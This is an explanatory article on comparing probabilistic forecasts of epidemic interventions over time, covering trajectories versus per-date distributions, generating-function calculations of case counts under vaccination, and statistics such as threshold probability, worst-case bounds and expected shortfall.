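# Comparing Probabilistic Forecasts of Intervention Outcomes over Time

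## What does a forecast over time contain beyond its average path?

A probabilistic forecast of an intervention gives the probability, at each future date, of each outcome that could follow an action such as a vaccination campaign. Public health agencies use these forecasts to choose between policies during an epidemic, and the same kind of forecast guides decisions in weather services, finance, fisheries and factory maintenance. A typical plot of one shows a line with a shaded band around it. The line is usually the mean or median of the possible outcomes on each date, and it omits much of what the model produced.

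### Trajectories, dates and counts

Epidemics are partly a matter of chance. One infected person recovers before meeting anybody, another infects a dozen guests at a wedding. A model that includes this chance therefore produces a different epidemic each time someone runs it. Each run is a trajectory: one possible course of the outcome over time, with a single value for every date. An ensemble is a collection of trajectories that together represent a forecast. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (2026), for example, presents a flu model that generated 512 trajectories of weekly hospital admissions for California, New York and other US states. If 51 of 512 trajectories pass some level in the first week of January, the forecast probability of passing it that week is about 10%. (The word has another common sense. Shandross, Howerton and colleagues (2026), in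 *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health*, use "ensemble" for the combined output of several different models. An ensemble of trajectories can come from just one.)

The marginal distribution for a date is the distribution of all the trajectories' values on that date, without regard to which value belongs to which trajectory. The joint distribution is the distribution of whole trajectories, and it includes how one date depends on another, for instance whether a bad first week tends to lead to a bad second one. Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation Model Forecasts*, give an example from finance. A risk manager may know the distribution of tomorrow's returns and the distribution of the next day's, but still be unable to tell whether losses will cluster or cancel out, which determines the risk of a large loss over the week.

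The horizon is how far ahead of the forecast date an outcome lies. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs a yearly flu forecasting exercise. Its rules, given in CDC's *FluSight forecast hub*, define horizons in seven-day steps from the Saturday after each submission deadline. The first deadline of the 2025–26 season was 19 November 2025, so a three-week horizon meant the week ending 13 December. The target window is the date or span of dates over which somebody wants to compare outcomes, such as one week in that season or the whole winter.

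Estimating what an intervention changes requires a second forecast, the baseline, for the same situation without the intervention. At most one of the two can come true. Modellers call forecasts that depend on stated conditions in this way scenario projections. Sherratt, Srivastava and colleagues (2024) explain in *Characterising information gains and losses when collecting multiple epidemic model outputs* that the probabilities in an ordinary forecast express how strongly the forecaster believes that something will happen, while those in a scenario projection hold only under the stated conditions. The modeller assigns no probability to the conditions themselves.

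The meaning of a forecast also depends on whether its values are new, concurrent or cumulative counts. Suppose a hospital admits 10 new patients a day and each stays five days. The concurrent count, the number of patients in beds at one time, settles at 50. The cumulative count reaches 300 after 30 days and can never fall, even after the epidemic ends. A shortage of beds depends on the concurrent count, while a stock of single-course treatments runs down with the cumulative count. Published forecasts differ in which counts they use. CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of April 1, 2026* (2026) gives new admissions per week, while *Combining models to generate consensus medium-term projections of hospital admissions*, on COVID-19 in England, treats admissions and bed occupancy as separate quantities.

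Boudreau, Allen and colleagues (2023) present several statistics for comparing epidemic interventions. They measure time in epidemic generations instead of days, with the cases in one generation infecting those in the next. They write $m_g$ for the number of cases in generation $g$ and $s_g$ for the cumulative total, so $s_g = m_0 + m_1 + \dots + m_g$. In their scheme, each case is infectious for only one generation, so the new cases in a generation are also the currently infectious ones. The two counts differ when time is measured in days.

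### Why the average path misleads

Take an outbreak that begins with a couple of cases. With probability 0.7 it dies out at 2 cases, and with probability 0.3 it takes hold and reaches 500. The mean final size is

$$0.7 \times 2 + 0.3 \times 500 = 151.4.$$

No trajectory ends near 151 cases. A health department that prepared for 151 would have far more than it needed in seven outbreaks out of ten, and less than a third of what it needed in the other three. The median does not help either, since it is 2 and does not reflect the possibility of a large outbreak.

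The mean is useful for estimating expected costs and totals across many outbreaks, although a town with one outbreak will have either 2 cases or 500. If every case costs the same to treat, the expected cost of an outbreak is 151.4 times the cost of one case. A country with a thousand separate outbreaks of this kind should expect about 151,400 cases in total.

The problem gets worse when choosing between interventions. Suppose one lowers the chance that the outbreak takes hold from 0.3 to 0.2 and leaves the size of a large outbreak at 500 cases. Another leaves the chance at 0.3 but limits a large outbreak to 334 cases. Their means are equal, since $0.8 \times 2 + 0.2 \times 500$ and $0.7 \times 2 + 0.3 \times 334$ are both 101.6. But if the town's clinics can treat only 400 people during the outbreak, the chance of exceeding their capacity is 20% with the first intervention and zero with the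 second.

Averaging can also hide when trajectories peak and how high. If two equally likely trajectories of weekly admissions each have a sharp peak of 100, one in week 3 and the other in week 7, and almost no admissions in the other weeks, their average has two waves of about 50, even though each trajectory has a single wave twice as high. With hundreds of trajectories and a spread of peak dates, the waves merge into one low, wide hump. Perez-Diaz and colleagues point out that this smooth line is mathematically correct, because each point properly summarizes its own date. But readers make a mistake if they treat the connected line as a forecast of what will happen, or use it to predict the date on which admissions will cross some limit.

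In *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts*, Raftery (2014) discusses school authorities, who often decide on closures from a single projection of enrolment. Even when that projection points down, there may be a substantial probability that enrolment will hold steady or rise, and reopening a closed school is difficult. Raftery suggests basing the decision on something like the 90th percentile of future enrolment instead of the mean or median.

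### The four forms of forecast

How much a user can recover depends on what the forecaster hands over. Perez-Diaz and colleagues sort forecasts over time into four forms.

| Form | What the forecaster supplies | A question it can settle | Links between dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single values | One number per date, usually a mean or median | What is the expected number of admissions next Friday? | Lost |
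| Quantiles | A few levels per date, such as the count that admissions have a 95% chance of staying at or below | In what range will admissions next Friday probably lie? | Lost |
| A distribution for each date | The probability of every possible value on that date | How likely are more than 500 admissions next Friday? | Lost |
| Sampled trajectories | Many complete courses of the outcome | How likely are more than 500 admissions on at least one day this month? | Kept |

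Without further assumptions, forecasts can be converted only from formats lower in the table to formats higher up. For example, the values of the trajectories on a given date can be used to compute a distribution, a quantile or a mean for that date. Converting the other formats to trajectories requires an assumption about how values on different dates depend on one another, because many joint distributions share the same marginals.

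Random samples form trajectories only if they are linked across dates. Hubverse is a collection of open-source tools and data standards for forecasting "hubs", collaborations in which several modelling teams submit predictions in a common format. According to hubverse's *Model output*, samples may record dependence between dates, but a forecaster may also draw them separately for each date, in which case they contain no more information than the marginal distributions. In the format described in hubverse's *Sample output type*, rows for different dates belong to the same trajectory if they share a sample number. CDC applies a similar rule in its flu exercise. Teams that submit samples must provide exactly 100 for each combination of place, date and horizon, linked across weeks, and CDC asks them not to generate samples from their quantiles afterwards.

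In mid-2022, the European COVID-19 Scenario Hub stopped collecting quantiles and began collecting up to 100 trajectories per model. Sherratt and colleagues used the change to find out what information the older format had lost. They took 5,920 trajectories from five models, covering Belgium, the Netherlands and Spain, and also reduced them to the median and 22 other quantiles for each week. By adding up each trajectory over the year, they found that 10% had a higher cumulative total than the preceding year. They could not meaningfully estimate that share, or the size and timing of peaks, from the weekly quantiles. The 10% pools cases and deaths across three countries and four scenarios, so it isn't the probability of a worse year in any one place.

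Trajectories contain more information, but many forecasters supply quantiles instead because they take little storage and a model can produce them without simulating anything. Computing time has been another reason, especially for time-series foundation models, which are large machine-learning models trained on many kinds of data series so that they can forecast a new one without retraining. Perez-Diaz and colleagues surveyed these models in 2025 and found that two-thirds produced only single values or a distribution for each date. *PathFM* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) still describes most leading models as predicting marginal quantiles. The model it presents generates several complete trajectories in roughly the time that a quantile model needs for one query, and it ranked second on a widely used test of marginal accuracy. Computing time and accuracy are therefore weaker reasons than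 they were for not supplying trajectories.

Distributions for each date can also be calculated directly from equations, without simulating trajectories. Boudreau and colleagues calculate the probability of every cumulative case count in each epidemic generation this way, and *Probability generating functions for epidemiological time series* (2026) applies the same family of methods to weekly flu admissions in California. These distributions are enough to answer questions about one generation or one week at a time.

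### Choosing an intervention and judging a forecast

"Comparing forecasts" can mean two different tasks. In one, a health department with two vaccination plans may run the same model under both and ask which set of outcomes it would prefer. The department accepts the model without testing it, so it can make the comparison before any outcomes are observed. It compares the plans using summaries of the predicted outcomes, such as the mean number of cases or the probability of exceeding a limit.

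The other reason to compare forecasts is to find out which forecaster deserves trust. Two forecasters predict the same outcome under the same conditions, and we score both once the outcome is known. Suppose one gave the outbreak above a 0.3 chance of taking hold and the other gave it 0.6. If the outbreak dies out at 2 cases, the first forecaster scores better, having given that ending a probability of 0.7 when the other gave it 0.4. A fair comparison needs many outbreaks, not just one. We can't infer from the scores whether the town should have vaccinated.

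Scores are penalties for the gap between a forecast and what happened. A common score for a single date is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares the whole forecast distribution with the observed value. Applying CRPS date by date ignores the links between dates. To assess trajectories, Yao and colleagues add the energy score, which compares entire forecast trajectories with the observed one, and the variogram score, which is based on the differences between values on pairs of dates.

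A ranking of interventions is only as good as the forecasts behind it, and scenario projections are harder to score than other forecasts. Sherratt and colleagues note that a poor match with later data may mean that the model was wrong, or only that the assumed conditions never occurred. Boudreau and colleagues lack suitable data to test their intervention forecasts against real epidemics, so they check them against computer simulations instead. Their calculated counts tend to be higher than the simulated ones. They argue that the ranking of strategies still holds because the relationships between the distributions are correct. That is plausible when comparing means, since if both forecasts are 20% too high, the lower one is still lower. It is less safe when comparing probabilities of passing a fixed limit, because the same inflation can push one forecast over the limit and leave the other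 under it.

Boudreau and colleagues argue that a forecast used to choose between interventions must be probabilistic and time-dependent, and that its user must then specify a statistic and a target window to suit the goal. They say most earlier comparisons relied on the average of the simulated outcomes, or on confidence intervals for derived measures such as the number of hospitalisations. But one community may want as few infections as possible on average, while another mainly wants to avoid overwhelming its hospitals, and the same policy may not serve both. Boudreau and colleagues propose four statistics: the expected number of cases, a worst-case bound that the number exceeds only with some small chosen probability, the probability of reaching a critical level, and the probability that the epidemic turns out no better with the intervention than without it.

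Forecasters outside epidemiology have also chosen a statistic to suit the goal. To set quotas for Inuit hunters in the 1990s, the International Whaling Commission needed to know how many bowhead whales the hunters could take without shrinking the population. As Raftery recounts, the commission's scientists calculated a full probability distribution for that number and recommended its 5th percentile as the upper limit on the quota. The middle of the distribution played almost no part in the debate. Over the following decade, the hunt continued and the whale population grew.

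The choice of time window can matter as much as the choice of statistic. In Boudreau and colleagues' vaccination example, a slower campaign aimed at the people with the most contacts does worse than a faster random one on all four statistics at generation 5, but better on all four by generation 10.

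## How is the full range of outcomes calculated when an intervention changes the odds?

To calculate case-count probabilities without simulation, Boudreau and colleagues treat an outbreak as a branching process, in which each case infects a random number of other people, independently of the other cases. They start with the probabilities of how many people a single case infects and use them to calculate the probabilities for the whole outbreak, one generation at a time. An intervention changes the single-case probabilities from some generation onwards, which changes the distribution of every later total.

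### A two-generation example

An outbreak starts with one case. Each case infects two other people with probability 0.5, and otherwise infects nobody. Generation 1 therefore has either no new cases or two, with equal probability, so the cumulative total is 1 or 3. If there are two new cases, each may infect two more people. The probability that neither does is 0.25, that only one does is 0.5, and that both do is 0.25. Generation 1 has two new cases with probability 0.5, so multiplying each of these probabilities by 0.5 gives the probability that the total is 3, 5 or 7 by generation 2.

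Suppose an intervention halves the chance of infecting anybody, from 0.5 to 0.25, starting with the cases in generation 1. It comes too late to affect the first case. If there are two new cases in generation 1, the probability that neither infects anybody rises to 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625. The probability that only one does is 0.375, and the probability that both do is 0.0625. Again, multiplying these by 0.5 gives the probabilities of the totals.

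| Total cases by generation 2 | No intervention | Intervention from generation 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.28125 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.1875 |
| 7 | 0.125 | 0.03125 |
| Mean | 3 | 2.5 |

The mean falls by only a sixth, but the chance of 7 cases falls by three-quarters, because a total of 7 requires both generation 1 cases to infect others, and the intervention halves each one's chance of doing so. A total of 3 becomes more than twice as likely, since some outbreaks that would have reached 5 or 7 now stop at 3. The same thing happens in Boudreau and colleagues' much larger example, where vaccination raises the probability of 100 to 400 cases but lowers the probability of even larger outbreaks.

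### Generating functions

Listing the branches by hand soon becomes impractical. A probability generating function is a polynomial, or an infinite series, that does the bookkeeping. For one case in the example without the intervention, it is

$$G(x) = 0.5 + 0.5x^2.$$

The exponents are the possible numbers of new infections, and the coefficients are their probabilities. Multiplying the generating functions of two independent counts gives the generating function of their sum, because the exponents add and the probabilities multiply. For two cases, $G(x)^2 = 0.25 + 0.5x^2 + 0.25x^4$, which has the same three probabilities as before. The slope of $G(x)$ at $x = 1$ is the mean number of new infections per case, which is one here.

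Earlier researchers had used generating functions to find the final size of an outbreak, but not its progress. Noël, Davoudi and colleagues (2008), in *Time evolution of epidemic disease on finite and infinite networks*, added the generations. They write $\psi^g_{sm}$ for the probability that there are $s$ cumulative cases by generation $g$, of which $m$ are new in that generation. They need both numbers because only the $m$ new cases can infect the next generation, while the people planning a response usually want to know $s$. All these probabilities go into one function of two variables:

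$$\Psi^g(x,y) = \sum_{s,m} \psi^g_{sm}\, x^s y^m.$$

The function for each generation follows from the previous one:

$$\Psi^g(x,y) = \Psi^{g-1}\big(x,\; G_{g-1}(xy)\big),$$

where $G_{g-1}$ is the generating function for the infections that one case in generation $g-1$ causes. Each $y$ stands for one infectious person, and the formula replaces it with that person's possible infections. Every new infection brings an $x$, because it adds one to the running total, and a $y$, because it can infect others in turn.

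In the example, $\Psi^0 = xy$ for the single first case. Replacing $y$ by $0.5 + 0.5x^2y^2$ gives

$$\Psi^1 = 0.5x + 0.5x^3y^2,$$

and doing it again gives

$$\Psi^2 = 0.5x + 0.125x^3 + 0.25x^5y^2 + 0.125x^7y^4.$$

The term $0.25x^5y^2$ means a 0.25 probability of 5 cases in total, 2 of them new. To include the intervention, we use $0.75 + 0.25x^2y^2$ in the second replacement and leave the first unchanged. Setting $y = 1$ gives the distribution of cumulative cases, and setting $x = 1$ gives the distribution of new cases. For larger outbreaks, a computer can evaluate the function at many points and recover the coefficients with a discrete Fourier transform.

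### From contacts to infections

Boudreau and colleagues model the population as a network of people joined by links. The single-case probabilities depend on how many contacts people have and how easily the disease passes along each link. The contact distribution gives the probability $p_k$ that a randomly chosen person has $k$ contacts.

That distribution applies to the first case, whom the model picks at random. Everybody else catches the disease through a contact, and people with many contacts are more likely to catch it that way. Suppose half the people in a town have one contact and half have three. The second group has three-quarters of all the link ends, so an infection that travels along a random link has a 0.75 chance of arriving at somebody with three contacts. One of those contacts is the person who passed on the infection, which leaves two others to infect. The number left over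 is the excess degree, and its distribution is

$$q_k = \frac{(k+1)\,p_{k+1}}{\sum_j j\,p_j}.$$

In this town, $q_0 = 0.25$ and $q_2 = 0.75$.

The transmission probability $T$ is the chance that an infectious person infects a given contact before recovering. If $T = 0.5$, a person with two remaining contacts infects none, one or both with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Averaged over everybody in the town who might catch the disease, a case infects nobody with probability 0.4375, one person with probability 0.375 and two with probability 0.1875. This calculation is equivalent to replacing $x$ by $1 - T + Tx$ in the generating function for the remaining contacts.

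Boudreau and colleagues assume a geometric contact distribution for their vaccination study, in which 40% of people have one contact, 24% have two, and each further number is 0.6 times as common as the one before. The average person has 2.5 contacts, but someone who caught the disease from another person has an average of 3 contacts besides that person. They also give the average number of infections per case as 3, which is strictly correct only if every contact leads to transmission.

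### How vaccination enters the calculation

Boudreau and colleagues extend the earlier method by giving each generation its own contact distribution and its own transmission probability, $T_g$. Under random vaccination, a share $V_g$ of the population is immune by generation $g$, so an infection that would have passed to a contact fails with probability $V_g$. Leaving aside changes over time,

$$T_g = (1 - V_g)\frac{\beta}{\beta + \gamma},$$

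where $\beta$ is the rate at which an infectious person transmits to each contact and $\gamma$ is the rate of recovery. If $\beta$ is four times $\gamma$, transmission happens before recovery 80% of the time. Vaccinating a quarter of the population at random lowers $T_g$ from 0.8 to 0.6. The contact distribution stays the same, since the vaccine reaches people with few contacts and people with many in proportion to their numbers.

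For targeted vaccination, the model removes the people with the most contacts first, along with their links, until the doses run out. It then recalculates the excess degree, with $V_g$ left at zero. With the geometric contacts above, vaccinating 0.5% of people at random blocks 0.5% of transmissions. If the same doses go to the best-connected 0.5%, who all have at least 11 contacts, the average number of remaining contacts falls by 10%, from 3 to about 2.7. A targeted campaign may take longer to carry out, though, so random vaccination could still be better by a given date.

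Other interventions can enter through the rates. Masks and better ventilation lower $\beta$, and a treatment that speeds recovery raises $\gamma$.

### Turning continuous time into generations

Generations do not match dates exactly. A person may infect a colleague on Monday and a flatmate the following Sunday, and both belong to the same generation. Allen, Boudreau and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting the diversity of early epidemic spread on networks*, looked for a way to convert one into the other. They say a generation emerges when its first member catches the disease, and they derive the expected time of emergence as

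$$\mathbb{E}[t(g)] = \frac{g}{\langle q \rangle \beta},$$

where $\langle q \rangle$ is the average excess degree. With 3 remaining contacts per case and a transmission rate of 0.1 per contact per day, a new generation emerges about every 3.3 days. In their simulations, the average times came close to this evenly spaced schedule.

Boudreau and colleagues use the same rate as a clock. While a person is infectious, three things can happen first: the person infects a given contact, the person recovers, or the clock moves on to the next generation. In generation $g$, the clock runs at rate $c_g = q_g\beta(1-V_g)$, where $q_g$ is the average excess degree. The probability that transmission comes first is $t_g$, and the probability that the clock does is $w_g$:

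$$t_g = \frac{\beta(1-V_g)}{\beta+\gamma+c_g}, \qquad w_g = \frac{c_g}{\beta+\gamma+c_g}.$$

If the clock comes first, the person is still infectious and the race starts again under the next generation's conditions. The full transmission probability is therefore

$$T_g = t_g + w_g T_{g+1}.$$

This allows a vaccination campaign to affect transmission by people who were already infectious when it began. With 3 remaining contacts, $\beta$ four times $\gamma$ and no vaccination, $t_g$ is about 0.24 and $w_g$ about 0.71. The full transmission probability is 0.8, as expected, but about 70% of transmissions happen after the clock has advanced at least once. So if a campaign starts in generation 4, much of the transmission by generation 3 cases will be subject to the higher level of immunity.

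The model still assigns everyone infected by a generation 3 case to the start of generation 4, no matter how late the infection happens. It therefore counts some infections too early and others too late, which introduces small errors.

### How closely the results match simulations

To check the calculation, Boudreau and colleagues simulated epidemics in continuous time. They built 150 networks of 20,000 people each and ran 500 simulations on every network, or 75,000 for each vaccination strategy. In both strategies, 0.5% of the population received the vaccine at each of generations 4, 6, 8 and 10. The calculated distributions have the right shape and change in the right way between generations, but by generation 10 they put too much probability on high case counts.

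The main cause is that the population is finite. A branching process never runs out of people to infect, whereas infectious people in a network of 20,000 increasingly meet others who have already had the disease. *Probability generating functions for epidemiological time series* gives a rule of thumb that the approximation begins to fail once the number of infected people passes the square root of the population. That is about 141 for 20,000 people, and the generation 10 distributions extend well past 400. The rule is cautious. In a simulated outbreak with California's population, the number infected passed the square root on day 38, but the calculated average stayed within 5% of the simulated one until day 91.

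Targeted vaccination adds another error. The best-connected people tend to catch the disease early, so in a simulation some of them have already had it by the time they are vaccinated. The calculation misses this because it assumes an endless supply of well-connected people. Boudreau and colleagues say this problem affects targeted vaccination more than random vaccination. If two strategies have similar outcomes, the unequal errors could reverse their ranking.

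Noël and colleagues had already worked out a correction for finite populations. As an outbreak grows, they lower the number of contacts among people still susceptible, because the best-connected people are infected first, and they lower the transmission probability, because some contacts have already caught the disease. They tested this with 100 million simulated epidemics on networks of only 1,000 people. The uncorrected distributions were wrong for large outbreaks, while the corrected ones matched the simulations very well at every generation. Boudreau and colleagues use the uncorrected form.

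The simulations do support the width of the calculated distributions. Allen and colleagues compared a network where people had very different numbers of contacts with one where the numbers were more alike. In both, an outbreak that had lasted to generation 6 was almost equally likely to have any total from 50 to 500 cases. They conclude that this wide range comes more from the randomness of transmission than from differences in numbers of contacts.

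### Assumptions

Agreement with the simulations shows that the calculation is nearly right for the model, but the model could still describe a real epidemic poorly. Boudreau and colleagues assume that people keep the same contacts throughout, apart from those that vaccination removes. They also assume that the vaccine protects perfectly from the start of the generation in which people receive it. In their model, nobody cuts back on socialising as cases rise, and immunity doesn't wane.

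The branching calculation also requires a network without loops, so that the infections each case causes are independent. Households break this rule because their members share contacts. Two infected parents can't both infect the same child, but the calculation treats each parent's contacts as different people. Allen and colleagues say that researchers can extend the method to include such clusters, and that the simpler version captures most of a network's important features.

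Boudreau and colleagues could not test their intervention forecasts on real epidemics because that would require data on contacts, transmission and recovery, as well as infection rates in communities before and after an intervention. Earlier work had compared real data with the general method's predictions of how outbreaks end, but that comparison did not test a forecast for generation 5 during a vaccination campaign.

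Errors in the contact data also affect the forecast. Boudreau, Thompson and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity analysis of epidemic forecasting and spreading on networks*, made small random changes to the distribution of infections per case and recalculated the chance that an outbreak dies out. When cases infect fairly similar numbers of people, this chance is most sensitive to the changes if each case infects one other on average, which is the threshold between shrinking and growing outbreaks. When a few superspreaders cause most of the infections, it is most sensitive above that threshold. A forecast can therefore be sensitive to bad data even when the disease is spreading fast. Their analysis doesn't cover the case counts in each generation.

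### Calculating or simulating

The alternative is to simulate a large ensemble, which also preserves how outcomes on different dates are related. A simulation can include households, changes in behaviour, waning immunity and almost anything else a modeller can describe.

The cost of this flexibility is computing time and sampling error. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) gives the standard formulas for the error that comes from using a limited number of runs, $R$. For a mean, it is the standard deviation across runs divided by $\sqrt{R}$. For a probability $p$, it is

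$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{R}}.$$

In the two-generation example, the calculation gives the chance of 7 cases with the intervention as exactly 0.03125. An ensemble of 500 runs would estimate it with a standard error of about 0.008, a quarter of the value. Halving that error would take four times as many runs.

Estimating an average takes far fewer simulation runs than estimating the probability of a rare outcome. In *A Hybrid ABM-PDE Framework for Real-World Infectious Disease Simulations* (2025), a detailed simulation of individual people met a 1% stability threshold after 92 runs. But an outcome with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has about a 37% chance of not appearing at all in 10,000 runs. *On Computer-Intensive Simulation and Estimation Methods for Rare Event Analysis* (2013) compares simulation estimates with exact answers for a population of 41 people. With 10,000 simulated epidemics, the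 estimated probabilities of outbreaks that infected nearly everyone were far too low. For probabilities below about one in a million, *Tensor product algorithms for inference of contact network from epidemiological data* (2024) notes that plain simulation may require too much computation to be usable.

Several methods can reduce the number of runs. Clémençon and colleagues describe importance sampling, in which the modeller makes infection artificially fast so that large outbreaks become common, then weights each run to correct for the change. It is difficult to choose how much to speed up infection. Splitting methods, which *Conditional-path Monte Carlo for rare stochastic dynamics on networks* (2026) reviews, instead copy the runs that pass a series of intermediate levels, so that more of the computing goes into outbreaks that are already growing. Modellers comparing two interventions can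 also use the same random draws in both simulations, as in *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024).

Neither these techniques nor an exact calculation can correct a wrong model. In a small population or a well-advanced outbreak, the branching method's overestimate may be a bigger problem than the sampling error of a few thousand simulation runs. The calculation's advantage is clearest early in an outbreak in a large population, especially for rare outcomes.

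### Recent extensions

Newer versions of the method work in ordinary time rather than in generations. *Modelling the Stochastic Importation Dynamics and Establishment of Novel Pathogenic Strains* (2024) derives generating functions in continuous time, with a transmission rate that can vary by date. An intervention that starts on a known day could be modelled as a change in that rate.

*Probability generating functions for epidemiological time series* uses fixed steps such as days. In its simplest model, the generating function for one infectious person over one step is

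$$G_t(x) = \big[\mu + (1-\mu)x\big]\, e^{\beta_t (x-1)}.$$

The part in brackets represents whether the person recovers, with probability $\mu$, or stays infectious. The exponential represents the number of new infections, which follows a Poisson distribution with mean $\beta_t$, the expected number of infections per step rather than the rate per contact. Further variables count the new cases in each week and allow for incomplete reporting, such as when only 20% of cases appear in the data.

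This version also covers how one week depends on another. Calculating the full joint distribution over many weeks would take too long because the number of combinations grows exponentially. The method therefore calculates the means, variances and covariances, and fits a standard distribution, usually a shifted lognormal, to them. Its forecasts of simulated epidemics were well calibrated. But the probabilities of extreme outcomes depend partly on the shape of the lognormal, so, unlike those from the two-generation calculation, they are not exact.

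The fitted version took 0.3 seconds to estimate the average number of infections per case from four weeks of simulated data, compared with 3.5 minutes for a standard simulation-based method. A model fitted to real flu admissions in California up to the end of November 2024 gave 98% intervals that contained all four of the following weekly counts. In some other states, the forecasts missed the start of the epidemic, and the intervals were generally too narrow. All of these forecasts were for an ordinary flu season, with no intervention to predict.

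## What do the expected count, the worst-case bound and the threshold probability each measure?

Three of the four statistics that Boudreau and colleagues propose, the expected count, the worst-case bound and the threshold probability, require only the distribution for one intervention on one date. (The probability of no improvement also requires the baseline.)

Suppose that an outbreak will have caused 10, 100 or 600 cases by a certain date, with these probabilities:

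| | 10 cases | 100 cases | 600 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Intervention A | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.04 |
| Intervention B | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 |

Intervention A turns most large outbreaks into medium ones. Intervention B stops most outbreaks early, but any it fails to stop become large.

### Expected count

The expected count is the probability-weighted average number of cases by a given date. In Boudreau and colleagues' notation, $\psi^g_s$ is the probability of $s$ cumulative cases by generation $g$, and

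$$\mathcal{X}^g_{mean} = \sum_{s=1}^{\infty} s\,\psi^g_s.$$

The expected count is 0.50 × 10 + 0.46 × 100 + 0.04 × 600 = 75 for A, 69 for B and 155 for the baseline. By this measure, B is slightly better than A.

Planners who use the expected count treat every case as equally bad, so an outbreak of 600 cases is 60 times as bad as an outbreak of 10. This is reasonable for the cost of tests, but less reasonable for deaths if hospitals run out of beds at 400 cases, because the 550th patient then gets worse care than the 50th. Planners who could estimate the extra harm could average harm instead of cases.

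The average can also depend heavily on rare outcomes. Of B's 69 expected cases, 60 come from an outcome with a probability of 0.10. *Calculating CVaR and bPOE for Common Probability Distributions* (Norton, Khokhlov and Uryasev, 2018) gives the extreme example of a Pareto distribution, in which the chance of exceeding a level $x$ is proportional to $1/x^a$ and the average is infinite if $a$ is 1 or less. A real epidemic can't exceed the size of the population, so its average is finite but depends on that size. If $a = 1$ and every outbreak has at least 10 cases, the average is about 86 cases in a town of 20,000 and 132 in a city of two million. In both places, 5% of outbreaks exceed 200 cases.

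### Threshold probability

The threshold probability is the chance of reaching or passing a critical level $c$:

$$\mathcal{P}^g_{flat} = \sum_{s=c}^{\infty} \psi^g_s.$$

The label "flat" refers to flattening the curve, the common goal of keeping an epidemic within the capacity of the health system. If $c$ is 500, the probability is 0.20 for the baseline, 0.04 for A and 0.10 for B, so A is now better by a wide margin.

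The threshold probability depends on the critical level $c$, which someone has to choose. At a critical level of 100, A has a threshold probability of 0.50 and B still has 0.10. A difference of one can matter because the formula counts outcomes equal to $c$. Raising the level from 100 to 101 cuts A's probability from 0.50 to 0.04. A hospital with 331 beds can take 331 patients, so its critical level in this formula should be 332.

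The main weakness of the threshold probability is that it ignores how far an outbreak is above or below the threshold. With a threshold of 500 cases, an outbreak of 501 counts the same as one of 50,000, and an outbreak of 10 counts the same as one of 499. Boudreau and colleagues also apply the formula to cumulative cases, not to the number of concurrent cases, which determines overcrowding.

### Worst-case bound

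To calculate the threshold probability, a planner fixes a level and looks up its probability. The worst-case bound works the other way round: the planner fixes a small tail probability and looks up the level. Boudreau and colleagues describe the result as the largest epidemic that has a realistic chance of occurring. They write $p_t$ for the tail probability and define the bound as

$$\mathcal{X}^g_{worst} = \underset{s'}{\operatorname{argmin}} \left| \sum_{s=s'}^{\infty} \psi^g_s - p_t \right|.$$

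In words, it is the count $s'$ for which the probability of $s'$ or more cases is nearest to $p_t$.

This definition can fail to pick a single value when the distribution has gaps. If the tail probability is 0.05, the chance of reaching any count from 101 to 600 with A is 0.04, and no other count has a probability nearer to 0.05, so all 500 counts tie. With B, the chance is 0.10 for counts from 11 to 600 and zero above that. Both differ from 0.05 by the same amount, so every count from 11 upwards ties. A program that returned the first tied value would give 101 for A and 11 for B, making B look much safer even though it has the higher chance of 600 cases.

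The usual definition of a quantile avoids the problem. The bound at tail probability $p$ is the smallest count that the outbreak has at most a probability $p$ of exceeding:

$$x_p = \min\{x : P(S > x) \le p\},$$

where $S$ is the number of cases. With A, the chance of more than 100 cases is 0.04, which is low enough, so the bound is 100. With B, the chance of more than 100 cases is 0.10, which is too high, and the bound is 600.

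The two definitions should agree to within one case in Boudreau and colleagues' vaccination study, because their contact distribution gives every count some probability. Simulated ensembles always have gaps because a few hundred runs cannot produce every possible count, so the quantile is the better definition to use with simulations.

The bound can also change abruptly with the tail probability. At 0.10, B's bound is 10 and A's is 100, so B looks better, but at 0.05, A looks better. At 0.03, both bounds are 600. At 0.50, the bound is the median, which is 10 for both interventions and the baseline.

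The bound and the threshold probability come from the same curve, so they give the same result when a planner uses them as pass-or-fail tests. Requiring at most a 5% chance of 500 or more cases is the same as requiring the 5% bound to be below 500. A passes both tests and B fails both. But two interventions that pass can still rank differently on the two statistics.

### Expected shortfall

"Worst-case" is a misleading name for a quantile. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, point out that the equivalent statistic in finance, value at risk, is the *minimum* loss in the worst few percent of cases. The worst-case bound is likewise the lowest case count among the worst outcomes. If A's large outbreak had 6,000 cases instead of 600, A's worst-case bound would still be 100 and its probability of 500 or more cases would still be 0.04, but its expected count would rise from 75 to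 291.

Expected shortfall, also known as conditional value at risk, adds the missing information by averaging the count across the worst share $p$ of outcomes. For an ensemble of 300 runs and a tail probability of $p = 0.05$, it is the average of the 15 largest counts.

An exact distribution needs a little more care. People often describe expected shortfall as the average beyond the bound, which is correct when the distribution has no jumps. In the example, A has only a 4% chance of more than 100 cases, so the worst 5% of outcomes must also include a small part of the 100-case outcome. The average is

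$$\frac{0.04 \times 600 + 0.01 \times 100}{0.05} = 500.$$

Averaging everything at or above the bound would give only 140, because half of A's outcomes are at 100 or more. Acerbi and Tasche's general formula subtracts the surplus. Written for case counts, where high values are bad, it is

$$ES_p = \frac{1}{p}\Big( E\big[S\,\mathbf{1}_{\{S \ge x_p\}}\big] - x_p\big(P(S \ge x_p) - p\big) \Big).$$

The first term adds up the cases at or above the bound, weighted by probability, and the second subtracts the part outside the worst share $p$. For A, the terms are 70 and 45, so the difference is 25, and dividing by 0.05 gives 500 again.

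| | Baseline | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected count | 155 | 75 | 69 |
| Probability of 500 or more cases | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Worst-case bound at 0.05 | 600 | 100 | 600 |
| Expected shortfall at 0.05 | 600 | 500 | 600 |

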